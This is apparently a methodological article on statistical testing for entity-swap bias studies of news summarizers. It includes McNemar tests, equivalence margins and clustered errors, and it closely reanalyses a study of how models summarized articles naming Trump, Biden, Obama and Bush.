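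*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing for the same reason when two language models answer the same questions, and calls the gain "free". By the formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference if both sides have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of only a third, apparently because of an arithmetic error.

### McNemar's test for named or not named

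When the feature has only two values, such as whether the summary names the politician, the pairs fit into a four-cell table. Here are 1,000 invented pairs.

| | A's summary names A | A's summary doesn't name A |
|---|---|---|
| **B's summary names B** | 700 | 90 |
| **B's summary doesn't name B** | 60 | 150 |

B appears in 790 summaries and A in 760. In 850 pairs the outcome is the same for both politicians, so those pairs give no information about which one the summarizer favors. McNemar's test uses only the other 150. If the name had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. With b for the pairs that name only B and c for those that name only A,

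χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (90 − 60)² / 150 = 6.0

which gives a p-value of about 0.014. The gap between the politicians is 30 in 1,000, or 3 percentage points. Its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N, or 1.22 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points. Treating the two sets of summaries as unrelated samples would give a p-value of 0.11 and hide the difference.

Statistical software offers several versions of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the exact conditional version's actual rate averaged 2.0%, so it misses real differences unnecessarily often. The formula above averaged 4.3% and never exceeded 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend either this formula or the mid-p version, which subtracts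 the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value and never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. They advise against the exact conditional version and the version with a continuity correction. With thousands of pairs, the choice hardly matters.

### Permutation tests, rank tests and the bootstrap

The t-test works well for thousands of pairs, even when the feature is a small whole number, because the mean of many differences is close to normally distributed. With few pairs, a permutation test is safer. If the name has no effect, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Five of the eight differences above are not zero, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. Five of them give a total of +4 or more and five give −4 or less, so the p-value is 10/32, or 0.31, nearly twice the t-test's figure.

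The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, then compares the ranks of the positive differences with those of the negative ones. It is useful when a few huge differences would dominate the mean, for example if a summarizer occasionally writes ten times the requested length. But it doesn't test the mean, so its result can conflict with the interval for Δ.

The bootstrap helps with measures that have no simple formula for the standard error, such as the inclusion odds ratio or the distinguishability score. The tester draws N articles at random from the collection, allowing repeats, keeps both versions of each, and recomputes the measure. The tester does this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain mean.

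*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compared name swaps with random edits. For each text, the researchers made 20 random word substitutions and counted a "win" if the name swap changed the model's decision and the substitutions changed it less often on average. They required wins in more than 55% of texts. A text can count as a win only if the name swap changes the decision, so a model that changed 40% of its decisions after name swaps and none after random edits would miss that threshold. Testing the difference between the two rates of change would avoid this problem.

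### A tiny p-value can come from a tiny difference

The standardized effect is the mean paired difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Rearranging the formula for t gives

standardized effect = d̄ / s = t / √N

so for any given effect, t grows with the square root of the number of pairs. The eight articles had a standardized effect of 0.54 and were far from significant. At the other extreme, Zhou and Tan had 157,648 articles about Trump. Their strongest category of result is a p-value below 10⁻²⁰, which requires a t of about 9.3. With that many pairs, a standardized effect of 9.3 / 397, or about 0.024, is enough.

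*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) suggests 0.14 as one possible benchmark for a "small" effect in paired data, which is about six times as large as 0.024. If 15% of pairs name only one of the two politicians, as in the McNemar example, an effect of 0.024 corresponds to a gap of about 0.9 percentage points between them. That gap would produce a p-value below 10⁻²⁰.

The true effects behind such p-values may be much larger than this minimum. Zhou and Tan's tables use arrows to show the direction of each difference and the range of its p-value, but readers have to use the published code to find how large the differences are. An arrow for p < 10⁻²⁰ could represent a gap too small for any reader to notice or one that changes most summaries.

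If a higher temperature makes summaries more random, the standard deviation of the paired differences (s) rises and the standardized effect falls, even if one politician still gets the same number of extra mentions on average. The tester should therefore report the average difference before the standardized effect, in its natural unit, such as mentions per summary or percentage points, and with its 95% interval.

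### Testing for the absence of a meaningful difference

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that a summarizer is unbiased. The test on the eight articles gave a p-value above 0.05, but the confidence interval still included differences of more than one extra mention per summary. An equivalence test can rule out effects large enough to matter, though no test can prove that Δ is exactly zero.

The tester first sets a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests:

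t₁ = (d̄ + m) / SE and t₂ = (d̄ − m) / SE

where SE is the standard error. A large positive t₁ rules out a true difference of −m or lower, and a large negative t₂ rules out a difference of +m or higher. If both p-values are below 0.05, the tester can conclude that Δ lies between −m and +m. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side.

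Combining this with the ordinary test gives four possible outcomes. The table shows invented differences between how often summaries name B and how often they name A, with a margin of 2 percentage points.

| Gap (points) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | −0.7 to 1.3 | No difference found, and any that exists is too small to matter |
| 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.4 to 1.2 | A real difference, but too small to matter |
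| 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 0.6 to 5.4 | A real difference, which may be large enough to matter |
| 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 | −1.4 to 3.4 | Unresolved |

A very large collection often produces the second outcome, and a very small one usually produces the last. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of how readily language models agree with their users, distinguishes unresolved results from confirmed nulls. One comparison found an effect of −7.8 percentage points, but the data could rule out only effects beyond 15.2 points, so the result counts as unresolved. Another found an effect of 0.7 points, within the 4.5-point margin the researchers had set beforehand. This is the only null result they assert.

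Choosing the margin is the hardest part. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, suggest asking what size of result would change a decision or still support a theory, and want researchers to state and defend the answer. As a fallback, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough data to detect. That makes sense when each observation is expensive, but with 157,648 articles it would give a margin so small that differences just beyond it would not matter. For a news summarizer, the best basis for the margin would be an experiment on how many extra mentions change readers' impressions of a politician.

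Another option is to take the margin from an earlier study. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five current models applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care that differed only in the applicant's name. Their margins were the gaps reported in a study of charitable aid, 0.090 points on a five-point rating and 0.067 places in a ranking of four. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White applicants. The 95% interval, from 0.002 to 0.092, barely excluded zero, but the equivalence test ruled out gaps beyond 0.084. Before the researchers corrected for the number of tests, this result fit the second row of the table.

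The study's first hiring rankings were too few to rule out a gap larger than its margin of 0.067 places, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.20. The study then added 12,000 ranked applications, which ruled out gaps beyond 0.052 places. It didn't extend the loan and medical rankings, where the smallest gaps it could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, and it reports that a gap of the published size remains possible there. The margin came from another study's result rather than from the effect of such a gap on applicants, so it doesn't show whether 0.067 places would matter to them.

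### When the pairs are not independent

The formulas so far assume that each paired difference is a separate piece of evidence. In an entity-swap test, this can fail in three common ways:

- **Syndicated copies.** Many newspapers print the same agency report, so one story can enter the collection dozens of times.
- **Repeated summaries.** Extra summaries of one article reduce only the noise from reruns.
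- **Several swaps of one article.** If a tester replaces Trump with Biden, Obama and Bush in turn, all three comparisons use the same original summary. If that summary happens to mention Trump rarely, all three differences rise together.

Suppose the collection contains each of the eight articles four times, with identical summaries. The copies add no information and the mean is still 0.5, but the ordinary formula is now applied to 32 pairs. The standard error falls from 0.33 to 0.16, t rises to 3.2, and the p-value drops from 0.17 to about 0.003.

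Clustered standard errors correct this. The tester puts related pairs into one cluster c, adds up their deviations from the mean within each cluster, and only then squares them:

SE = (1/N) √( Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄) )² )

If the pairs in a cluster are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error, but if they are copies, the deviations add up and increase the standard error. For the 32 pairs, with the usual correction for a small number of clusters, the standard error is again 0.33 and t is again 1.53.

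On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Zhou and Tan report plain paired t-tests on a news collection that probably contains syndicated stories. If their standard errors also tripled, a t of 9.3 would fall to 3.1, and the p-value would rise from 10⁻²⁰ to about 0.002. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes paired and clustered analysis, so testers don't need to write the formula themselves.

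If every article has the same number of repeats, it is even simpler to average them before the test. Steen and Markert used 20 versions of each article, and their results show why the number of texts can mislead. They report two intervals for each score. For Llama-2 13B's word-list score of 0.07, one runs from 0.06 to 0.07 and the other from 0.04 to 0.09. The narrow interval seems to allow only for the choice of versions. The wide one seems to allow for the choice of articles, so it is more relevant to how the model would treat other news.

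A mixed-effects model handles repeats by describing where the variation comes from. For two politicians and several summaries of each version, the equation is

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁ nameᵢⱼ + uᵢ + vᵢ nameᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| yᵢⱼ | The feature's value in summary j of article i |
| nameᵢⱼ | 1 if the article version names B, 0 if it names A |
| β₀ | The average value when the article names A |
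| β₁ | The average effect of changing A to B, which is Δ |
| uᵢ | How far article i lies above or below β₀ when it names A |
| vᵢ | How much the name's effect in article i differs from the average effect |
| eᵢⱼ | Rerun variation |

The software estimates β₀ and β₁ as single numbers, called fixed effects. It treats uᵢ and vᵢ as random draws, one of each per article, and estimates how widely they vary. The term uᵢ accounts for the pairing by absorbing whatever makes one article produce more mentions than another. Without vᵢ, the model would assume that the name has the same effect in every article, and would treat ten summaries of one article as ten independent pieces of evidence about Δ.

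Rickman used a larger equation of this kind for summaries of care notes. The data had 29,616 rows from only 617 notes, because each note was used with two genders, four summarizers and six maximum lengths. The equation has fixed effects for gender, summarizer, maximum length and the combination of gender and summarizer. It also gives each note its own random starting level for each summarizer. It has no term like vᵢ to let the effect of gender vary between notes, which could make the standard errors too small. Rickman guarded against such problems by repeating the analysis with a bootstrap and several other kinds of model.

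A null test can reveal errors in the scoring or the code. The tester summarizes the same version of each article twice, labels one set of summaries "A" and the other "B", and runs the whole analysis. Since the true difference is zero, about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran this check on 40 model configurations. For one set of questions, 2 of the 40 intervals excluded zero, as expected. The check won't reveal the problem with syndicated copies, because chance differences between reruns are independent from one copy to the next.

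### A claim about parties needs many politicians

Testing more articles gives a more precise estimate of how differently a summarizer treats Trump and Biden, but not of how differently it treats Republicans and Democrats in general. To generalize from the politicians in the test to their parties, the tester has to know how much the summarizer's treatment varies among politicians of the same party, and two per party are hardly enough to estimate that.

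Psychologists call this mistake the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, studied it in brain imaging, where researchers show participants a small set of faces or words and draw conclusions about faces or words in general. In their simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, a model that allowed for those differences reduced the standardized effect by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants made the usual analysis more misleading, because it increased the statistical confidence in effects that were specific to the stimuli used. In an entity-swap test, articles correspond to participants and politicians to stimuli.

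The mixed-effects model needs one more term. If k stands for the politician and partyₖ is 1 for one party and 0 for the other, the equation becomes

yᵢₖⱼ = β₀ + β₁ partyₖ + uᵢ + vᵢ partyₖ + pₖ + eᵢₖⱼ

Now β₁ is the average difference between the parties, and vᵢ allows that difference to vary by article. The new random effect pₖ is how far politician k's summaries depart from the average for the party. Suppose there are K politicians per party, N articles, and every article appears under every name. If τ is the standard deviation of the politicians' effects, and σ that of the remaining differences between articles, the standard error of the party difference is approximately

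SE = √( 2τ²/K + σ²/N )

Increasing N shrinks only the second part. The table uses a τ of 0.1 mentions and a σ of 1.

| | 1,000 articles | 100,000 articles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 politicians per party | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| 20 politicians per party | 0.045 | 0.032 |

With two politicians per party, a hundredfold increase in articles lowers the standard error by only 5%. The problem is worse than the table shows, because four politicians provide so little information about τ that the 95% interval must extend 4.3 standard errors, or 0.43 mentions, in each direction. Zhou and Tan use Trump, Bush, Biden and Obama, also two per party, so a claim about parties based on these four would face the same limit. Zhou and Tan don't make that claim, and a test of the four individuals needs no term for politicians.

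The same caution applies to names that stand for race or gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue.

Ideally, every politician appears in every article. If that is impractical, each article should at least appear equally often with each party. Vohra and Ravikiran found that a flaw in the schedule of one side experiment had tied certain names to certain job applications. The applications shown with Black names there had averaged 2.96 points in the main experiment, against 3.39 for those shown with White names. As a result, one reworded prompt seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 points for Black applicants, but the penalty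 shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications. They also repeated their main analysis leaving out one name at a time, and no result moved by more than 0.02. A political test should do the same, since a single politician, such as Trump, might account for an apparent party difference.

### Correcting for many tests

Zhou and Tan's three main tables cover name mentions, "Vice President" and "administration". They have 24, 48 and 48 cells, and each cell is a separate test. With a limit of 0.05, about 6 of the 120 cells would show an arrow by chance even if no differences existed. Many of the arrows stand for p-values far too small for chance to explain, so the results just under 0.05 are the most doubtful.

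The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 120 tests the limit becomes about 0.0004, which makes even one false positive unlikely but also misses many real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. To hold this rate at 5%, the tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. The largest p-value that meets its limit is significant, and so are all the smaller ones.

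| Feature (invented results) | Rank k | p-value | Limit 0.05 × k/5 | Within limit? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mentions | 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Summary length | 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| "Administration" | 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| Sentiment | 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No | No |
| Entity coverage | 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No | No |

Summary length misses its own limit but still counts as significant because a larger p-value further down the table meets its limit. Without a correction, four of the five results would be significant, and with Bonferroni only name mentions would be. The method used in the table works when the tests are independent or tend to rise and fall together, which is usually true of related features.

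The correction has to include every test the tester ran, not just those in the final report. *When Names Change Verdicts* corrected 330 tests together, across 11 models and 30 kinds of decision. Vohra and Ravikiran named one primary test before collecting data and corrected their 36 planned comparisons as a group. None of the 36 remained significant, including the hiring result whose interval had barely excluded zero.

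Testers can also err by concluding that two summarizers differ because only one shows a significant effect. Suppose one shows an effect of 0.10 mentions and the other 0.04, both with a standard error of 0.04. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.057, so t is barely above 1. If both summarizers processed the same articles, the tester can subtract one's paired difference from the other's for each article and test the mean of the results.

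### How many articles to use

The tester can calculate the sample size in advance from the smallest difference that matters, δ, and the standard deviation of the paired differences, s, which a pilot of a few hundred articles can supply. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 0.05 level, the number of pairs should be

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ² ≈ 7.85 × s² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Suppose 15% of pairs name only one politician, as in the McNemar example, and a gap of 2 percentage points would matter. Then s² is about 0.15, and N is 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.02², or about 2,940 pairs. An equivalence test with the same margin needs slightly more, roughly 3,210 pairs if the true gap is zero, because Lakens's formula replaces 7.85 with (1.645 + 1.28)², or about 8.56. Halving δ quadruples both sample sizes.

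These counts are for independent articles. If a pilot shows that clustering raises the standard error by half, the tester needs 1.5², or 2.25, times as many articles. When the collection has a fixed size, the tester can instead calculate the smallest difference the test has an 80% chance of detecting, which Kaplan gives as 2.8 standard errors.

A few thousand articles are therefore enough for most questions about two politicians. Summarizing 3,210 articles under 49 different names takes no more effort than summarizing 157,648 altered articles, and would support a claim about parties much better. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) gives similar advice for reaction-time experiments, recommending at least 1,600 observations per condition, for example from 40 participants and 40 stimuli. That figure doesn't carry over to summaries, but as with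 participants and stimuli, having many articles can't make up for having few names, or vice versa.

### What to report

- The main feature, the smallest difference that matters, and when the tester fixed them
- The numbers of pairs, separate stories, politicians and summaries per version
- The number of pairs left out, including refusals, for each politician
- The feature's mean for each politician, and the mean paired difference in its natural unit with a 95% interval
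- The standard deviation of the paired differences and the standardized effect
- The exact p-value, and how the standard error allows for related pairs
- The 90% interval and the equivalence test, if the report claims there is no meaningful bias
- The smallest difference the test could reliably detect
- The number of tests run and the correction used

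## What the Trump and Biden swaps found

Zhou and Tan's three abstractive summarizers named Trump less often than they named Biden, Obama or Bush. They also tended to call Biden "Vice President" after he had become president, and to use the word "administration" less when an article named Trump. The findings are now mainly of historical interest because all four summarizers in the study predate today's chat models.

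### The four summarizers

| Summarizer | Kind | Training before it learned to summarize |
|---|---|---|
| PreSumm | Extractive | Uses BERT, a general language model from Google |
| PEGASUS | Abstractive | Writing whole sentences that were missing from a text |
| BART | Abstractive | Restoring a text after deliberate damage to it |
| ProphetNet | Abstractive | Predicting several upcoming words at once |

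The three abstractive models then learned to summarize from CNN/DailyMail, whose articles date from 2007 to 2015. For most of that period Obama was president and Biden was vice president, while Trump was a businessman and television host who began his campaign in June 2015. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* that the standard text collections for the earlier training stage contain nothing from after 2019. The articles in the swap test come from 2020 and 2021, so the models had to summarize events that happened after their training data ended.

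### How to read the arrows

Zhou and Tan report each paired t-test as a row of arrows and leave the means and exact p-values to their code.

| Symbol | p-value |
|---|---|
| Four arrows | Below 10⁻²⁰ |
| Three arrows | Below 0.001 |
| Two arrows | Below 0.01 |
| One arrow | Below 0.05 |
| Dash | 0.05 or higher |

An upward arrow means the feature was more frequent in summaries of the altered articles, and a downward arrow means it was more frequent in summaries of the originals. A model that always names Biden more often than Trump therefore gets an upward arrow when Biden replaces Trump and a downward arrow when Trump replaces Biden.

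The next table counts the dashes, which mark tests without a significant difference.

| Summarizer | Name mentions (6 tests) | "Vice President" (12 tests) | "Administration" (12 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSumm | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| PEGASUS | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| BART | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ProphetNet | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Name mentions differ significantly in 23 of 24 tests, and the two other features in 67 of 96. Those two features have more tests because Zhou and Tan ran 2020 and 2021 separately, which leaves fewer articles in each test and makes significance harder to reach. Some non-significant results are also unsurprising for "Vice President", since a third of its tests replace Trump with Obama or Bush, and Trump, Obama and Bush were never vice president.

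### Which summaries changed most

PreSumm's two summaries of an article were the most alike on average, as one would expect from an extractive model. ProphetNet's were the least alike, and their similarity varied the most from article to article.

Zhou and Tan presented an earlier version of the study at a 2023 workshop, using a slightly larger collection and only the Trump and Biden swaps. Putting Biden into Trump articles changed the summaries more than putting Trump into Biden articles. This is weak evidence about the effect of the names themselves, because the two swaps start from different articles. The difference may only be due to the Trump articles being more often about Trump.

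Articles that focus on the politician produced the largest changes. Zhou and Tan compared word frequencies and found that, for all four models, "trump" was the word most typical of the quarter of Trump articles whose summaries changed most, with z-scores from 93 for ProphetNet to 325 for BART. In the Biden articles, it was "biden". "Impeachment" and "infrastructure" were also typical of articles whose summaries changed a lot, while "county", "police" and "market" were typical of those whose summaries barely changed.

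Zhou and Tan conclude that the models represent the two men differently when an article focuses on one of them. But swapping the names in an article that mentions Trump twenty times requires twenty edits, and the amount of editing alone could produce the same pattern. Comparing the swaps with harmless edits of the same size would show how much of the pattern remains after accounting for the amount of editing.

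ProphetNet's word lists show that its least similar summaries came from articles that often used "you", "do", "if" and "n't", and its most similar ones from articles with "said" and "reuters". Its output seems to have been less stable for conversational writing and opinion than for agency reports, a difference unrelated to Trump or Biden.

### Fewer mentions of Trump's name

Zhou and Tan described the difference in name mentions as extra emphasis on Biden in the workshop version of their paper, and as reduced emphasis on Trump in the published version. A test with two names can't distinguish these descriptions, because the gap looks the same whichever name is unusual. Adding Obama and Bush made it possible to tell them apart, and Trump was the least mentioned of the four in abstractive summaries.

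All three abstractive models named Biden more often in both directions of the swap. Editing damage is an unlikely explanation, because it would tend to shift the number of mentions the same way after either swap. The evidence from PreSumm is weaker because, in the workshop version, the model named Biden more often when he replaced Trump but showed no significant difference when Trump replaced Biden. An editing effect about as large as the name's effect would produce that result.

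The workshop version also repeated the comparison using only articles about COVID-19, and Biden was still more likely than Trump to be named. So the difference doesn't depend on stories that fit only one of the two men, such as those about impeachment.

The swaps from Biden to Obama and Bush gave less consistent results. BART named Obama less often than Biden, but Bush more often. ProphetNet named both more often than Biden. Party therefore can't explain the whole result. ProphetNet may name any replacement for Biden more often than Biden himself, with Trump as an exception. Zhou and Tan could have tested this with fictional names, but they didn't use any.

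One of the published pairs shows why fewer mentions can't be read as worse treatment. PEGASUS summarized an article about COVID-19 in federal prisons. With Trump's name in the article, the summary mentions no politician and gives only figures, which are 309 infected inmates at a prison complex in Terre Haute, Indiana, more than 6,000 federal inmates ill, and 163 dead. With Biden's name in the article, the last sentence, which is cut off, blames the deaths on the Biden administration's "callous indifference to human life." Biden gets one more mention than Trump, in an accusation. Zhou and Tan print the pair to illustrate the "administration" result, but it fits the name result equally well.

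### "Vice President" Biden in 2021

Most of the models used "Vice President" more often when the article named Biden, even for articles from 2021, when he was president for all but the first few weeks. The count covers every use of the phrase, including those that refer to Mike Pence or Kamala Harris. But both versions of an article mention Pence or Harris equally often, and the published examples leave little doubt that the extra uses refer to Biden.

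In January 2021, Biden canceled a rehearsal for his inauguration because of threats. PEGASUS's summary of the unaltered article wrongly calls him "Vice President-elect Joe Biden", which mixes his old office with his new one. When Trump's name replaces Biden's in the article, the summary says that "President-elect Donald Trump" canceled the rehearsal, using the title that Biden should have had in the first summary.

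The same thing happens when Biden's name replaces Trump's in an article about Trump. Snapchat banned Trump after the attack on the Capitol, and PEGASUS's summary of the original article says that Snapchat suspended "President Trump's account", while its summary of the altered article attributes the account to "Vice President Joe Biden".

The error can also occur without an entity swap. Cheang and colleagues gave PEGASUS a 2021 CNN article about "President Joe Biden" and his vaccination plans, and the summary began with "Vice President Joe Biden". A later section covers whether such an error counts as political bias or outdated knowledge.

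### Other facts the models added

The study counts only one invented detail, "Vice President", but the examples contain others, and some of them change with the name. PEGASUS's summary about Amanda Gorman contains the false claim that Biden read her inaugural poem. After the swap, the false claim is that "first lady Michelle Obama" read it at President Trump's inauguration.

ProphetNet's summary of an opinion piece about Trump's second impeachment trial lists ways Trump might stay in politics or fade from view. When Biden's name replaces Trump's in the article, the summary suggests that he "could be a strong candidate in 2016" and ends by suggesting that he might be a candidate for vice president. Both suggestions would have been reasonable in 2015, the last year covered by the CNN/DailyMail articles.

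The journalists named in the summaries also vary with the politician. When Zhou and Tan compared word frequencies, "kohn" and "sally" were among the words most typical of ProphetNet's Trump summaries, and "frum" and "david" among those most typical of its Biden summaries. This held in both directions of the swap, so the same article could produce a different commentator depending on which politician it named. Sally Kohn and David Frum both wrote opinion columns for CNN, which supplied much of the training data. Some articles may have quoted them, but other mentions may be invented, like PEGASUS's reference to Ruben Navarrette.

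### "Administration"

The abstractive models generally used "administration" less often with Trump's name than with Biden's. Zhou and Tan interpret this as a more individualistic portrayal of Trump.

A BART pair about the attack on the Capitol illustrates the idea. In the original article, an opinion piece, Kevin Burns compares the attack to an aircraft accident with a long chain of causes. The summary of the original puts part of the blame on "Trump himself". The summary of the Biden version doesn't blame Biden and refers only to his administration, in the phrase "unrelenting disrespect heaped on the current administration". The pair also runs against the name-mention result, since the first summary mentions Trump twice and the second never mentions Biden.

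Several results don't fit the general pattern:

- **PreSumm, 2021 articles:** "administration" was more frequent with Trump than with Biden, in both directions of the swap.
- **PEGASUS, 2021 articles:** it was less frequent with Obama than with Trump.
- **BART, 2021 articles:** it was more frequent with Bush than with Biden.

PreSumm's reversal is the most informative of these. In an extractive model, a higher count means the model picked more sentences containing the word. If language models trained on news generally gave a more individualistic picture of Trump, we would expect PreSumm to pick fewer such sentences for him. Zhou and Tan limit their conclusion to abstractive models, and the reversal supports that limit.

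Even for those models, word frequencies suggest two other explanations. The first is a change of wording. When Trump replaced Biden, all three abstractive models used "white" and "house" more often, with z-scores between 3 and 6, so they may sometimes have written "the White House" instead of "administration". This increase is much weaker than the fall in "administration" (z-scores between 11 and 14) and probably can't account for all of it.

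The other possible explanation is that some of the extra uses of "administration" in the Biden summaries refer to the Obama administration, in which Biden served. ProphetNet's summaries mentioned Obama far more often when an article named Biden, with a z-score of 14.7 in the Trump articles, higher than the 10.5 for "administration". PEGASUS showed a weaker increase. Counting "Biden administration" and "Trump administration" as whole phrases would show whether this explanation is right.

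### Less emphasis on Trump, or fewer uses of his name?

Zhou and Tan interpret the lower rate of name mentions for Trump as reduced emphasis on his presence. But the rate also falls if summaries about him are longer or call him "the president", and their appendix has evidence of both.

**Length.** A ProphetNet pair about a COVID-19 vaccination shows how the longer summaries for Trump lower his rate of mentions. Each man is named twice, but the Biden summary has 29 words and the Trump summary has 32, so the rates are 6.9 and 6.3 mentions per 100 words.

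With 157,648 articles, a tiny difference in summary length could produce arrows by itself. Suppose that summaries use the name twice per 100 words, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, and Trump's summaries are 1% longer with the same number of mentions. The rate then falls by 0.02, the standardized effect is 0.013, and t is about 5.3, which is enough for three arrows. A 2% difference would produce four arrows.

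Whether length explains the whole result depends on the size of the gap in name mentions, which we can estimate roughly from the z-scores. In the Trump articles, the z-scores for more frequent use of the name in the Biden version are 37.4 for PEGASUS, 20.2 for BART and 8.9 for ProphetNet. If the name occurs about 100,000 times in each set of summaries, which is a guess, its share of all words is about 18% higher with Biden for PEGASUS, 9% higher for BART and 4% higher for ProphetNet. Halving the guess would make these gaps about 1.4 times as large, and doubling it would make them about 0.7 times as large. Zhou and Tan describe the differences in length as small, so length is unlikely to explain PEGASUS's result, though it might explain a good part of ProphetNet's.

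**"The president" instead of "Trump".** To see whether the extra uses of "president" in the Trump summaries could make up for the missing names, we can turn z-scores into counts. When a word appears a times in one set of summaries and b times in another set of about the same total length,

z ≈ (a − b) / √(a + b)

so the difference a − b is about z × √(a + b). If "president" is as common in the summaries as the politician's name, the square roots are equal, and dividing one z-score by the other gives the share of missing names that extra uses of "president" could replace.

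| Articles and summarizer | z for the name (more with Biden) | z for "president" (more with Trump) | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump articles, PEGASUS | 37.4 | 4.6 | 12% |
| Trump articles, BART | 20.2 | 9.8 | 49% |
| Trump articles, ProphetNet | 8.9 | 7.7 | 87% |
| Biden articles, PEGASUS | 30.6 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Biden articles, BART | 19.6 | 5.8 | 30% |
| Biden articles, ProphetNet | 10.8 | 11.0 | 102% |

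If "president" is only half as common as the name, the shares fall by about 30%. But "Vice President" also contains the word and is more common with Biden, so the true increase in "the president" for Trump is larger than the table shows. "President Trump" is a further complication, because the title accompanies the name instead of replacing it.

For ProphetNet, the title could replace nearly all the missing names, so reduced emphasis may be the wrong description. For PEGASUS, it could replace only about a tenth. PEGASUS also used "his" more often with Biden in both swap directions, so pronouns probably don't replace the missing names either. BART falls between the two.

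Zhou and Tan make their claim about emphasis for the abstractive models, but surprisingly, PreSumm also used "president", "he" and "his" more often with Biden, in both directions of the swap. This would happen if PreSumm selected more sentences about the man himself when his name was Biden. The evidence is thin, because the z-scores are only between 1.6 and 3.7 and the words were picked from a large vocabulary.

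**Names inside other phrases.** "The Biden administration" counts as a mention of Biden, so the "administration" result and the name-mention result overlap. If "administration" is a quarter as common as the name, the same calculation for the Trump articles suggests that such phrases could account for up to 17% of the gap for PEGASUS, 26% for BART and 59% for ProphetNet. These are upper limits because some of the extra uses of "administration" refer to Obama's or have no name attached.

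### A reanalysis that would settle it

The rough calculations above depend on guesses about how common each word is. With the released data and code, or by running the four public models again, a tester could replace the guesses with counts:

1. Mark every reference to the politician in both summaries of each pair, and label it as a name, a title, a pronoun or part of a phrase such as "the Biden administration".
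2. Compute the paired difference in the number of references of each kind, without dividing by length, and report the difference in length separately.
3. Compare how many summaries in each set refer to the politician at all.
4. Give each difference a 95% interval based on clustered standard errors.

If the summaries name Trump less often than Biden but refer to both men equally often overall, the models only refer to Trump differently. If they also refer to Trump less often overall, and more of the Trump summaries omit him entirely, Zhou and Tan's reading is right. The answer may vary by model, and the word frequencies suggest it would differ between PEGASUS and ProphetNet.

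## Swap tests on newer models and other attributes

No published study appears to have repeated the Trump and Biden swap on summaries by models from 2025 or 2026. In their July 2026 audit of browser summaries, Xia and colleagues still call political bias in AI news summarizers largely unexplored. So nobody knows whether a current chat model would name Trump less often than Biden, as Zhou and Tan's abstractive models did.

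The available evidence is indirect. Some researchers have swapped politicians or parties but asked models for something other than a summary. Others have compared summaries after swapping gender or race, and still others have studied political summaries without swapping anything.

### Party names in models of 2026

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, come closest to a rerun. In May and June 2026 they tested three chat models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Flash. Each model received a short passage explaining a party's position on an issue and had to state that position in its own words. The passages came from official voting guides to the 2025 German and Dutch elections and covered 15 parties. Three smaller language models then answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it captured the position and whether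 it softened the party's language.

In one test condition, which works much like an entity swap, the researchers kept a party's name but replaced its passage with one from the ideologically most distant party. The models' average score stayed within one percentage point of the 97% they reached with the true passages, so they reported the false positions about as faithfully as the real ones. They did this even though they had learned a good deal about the parties in training. When the researchers removed the passage, Claude and Qwen often answered anyway, and those answers matched the party's actual position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen.

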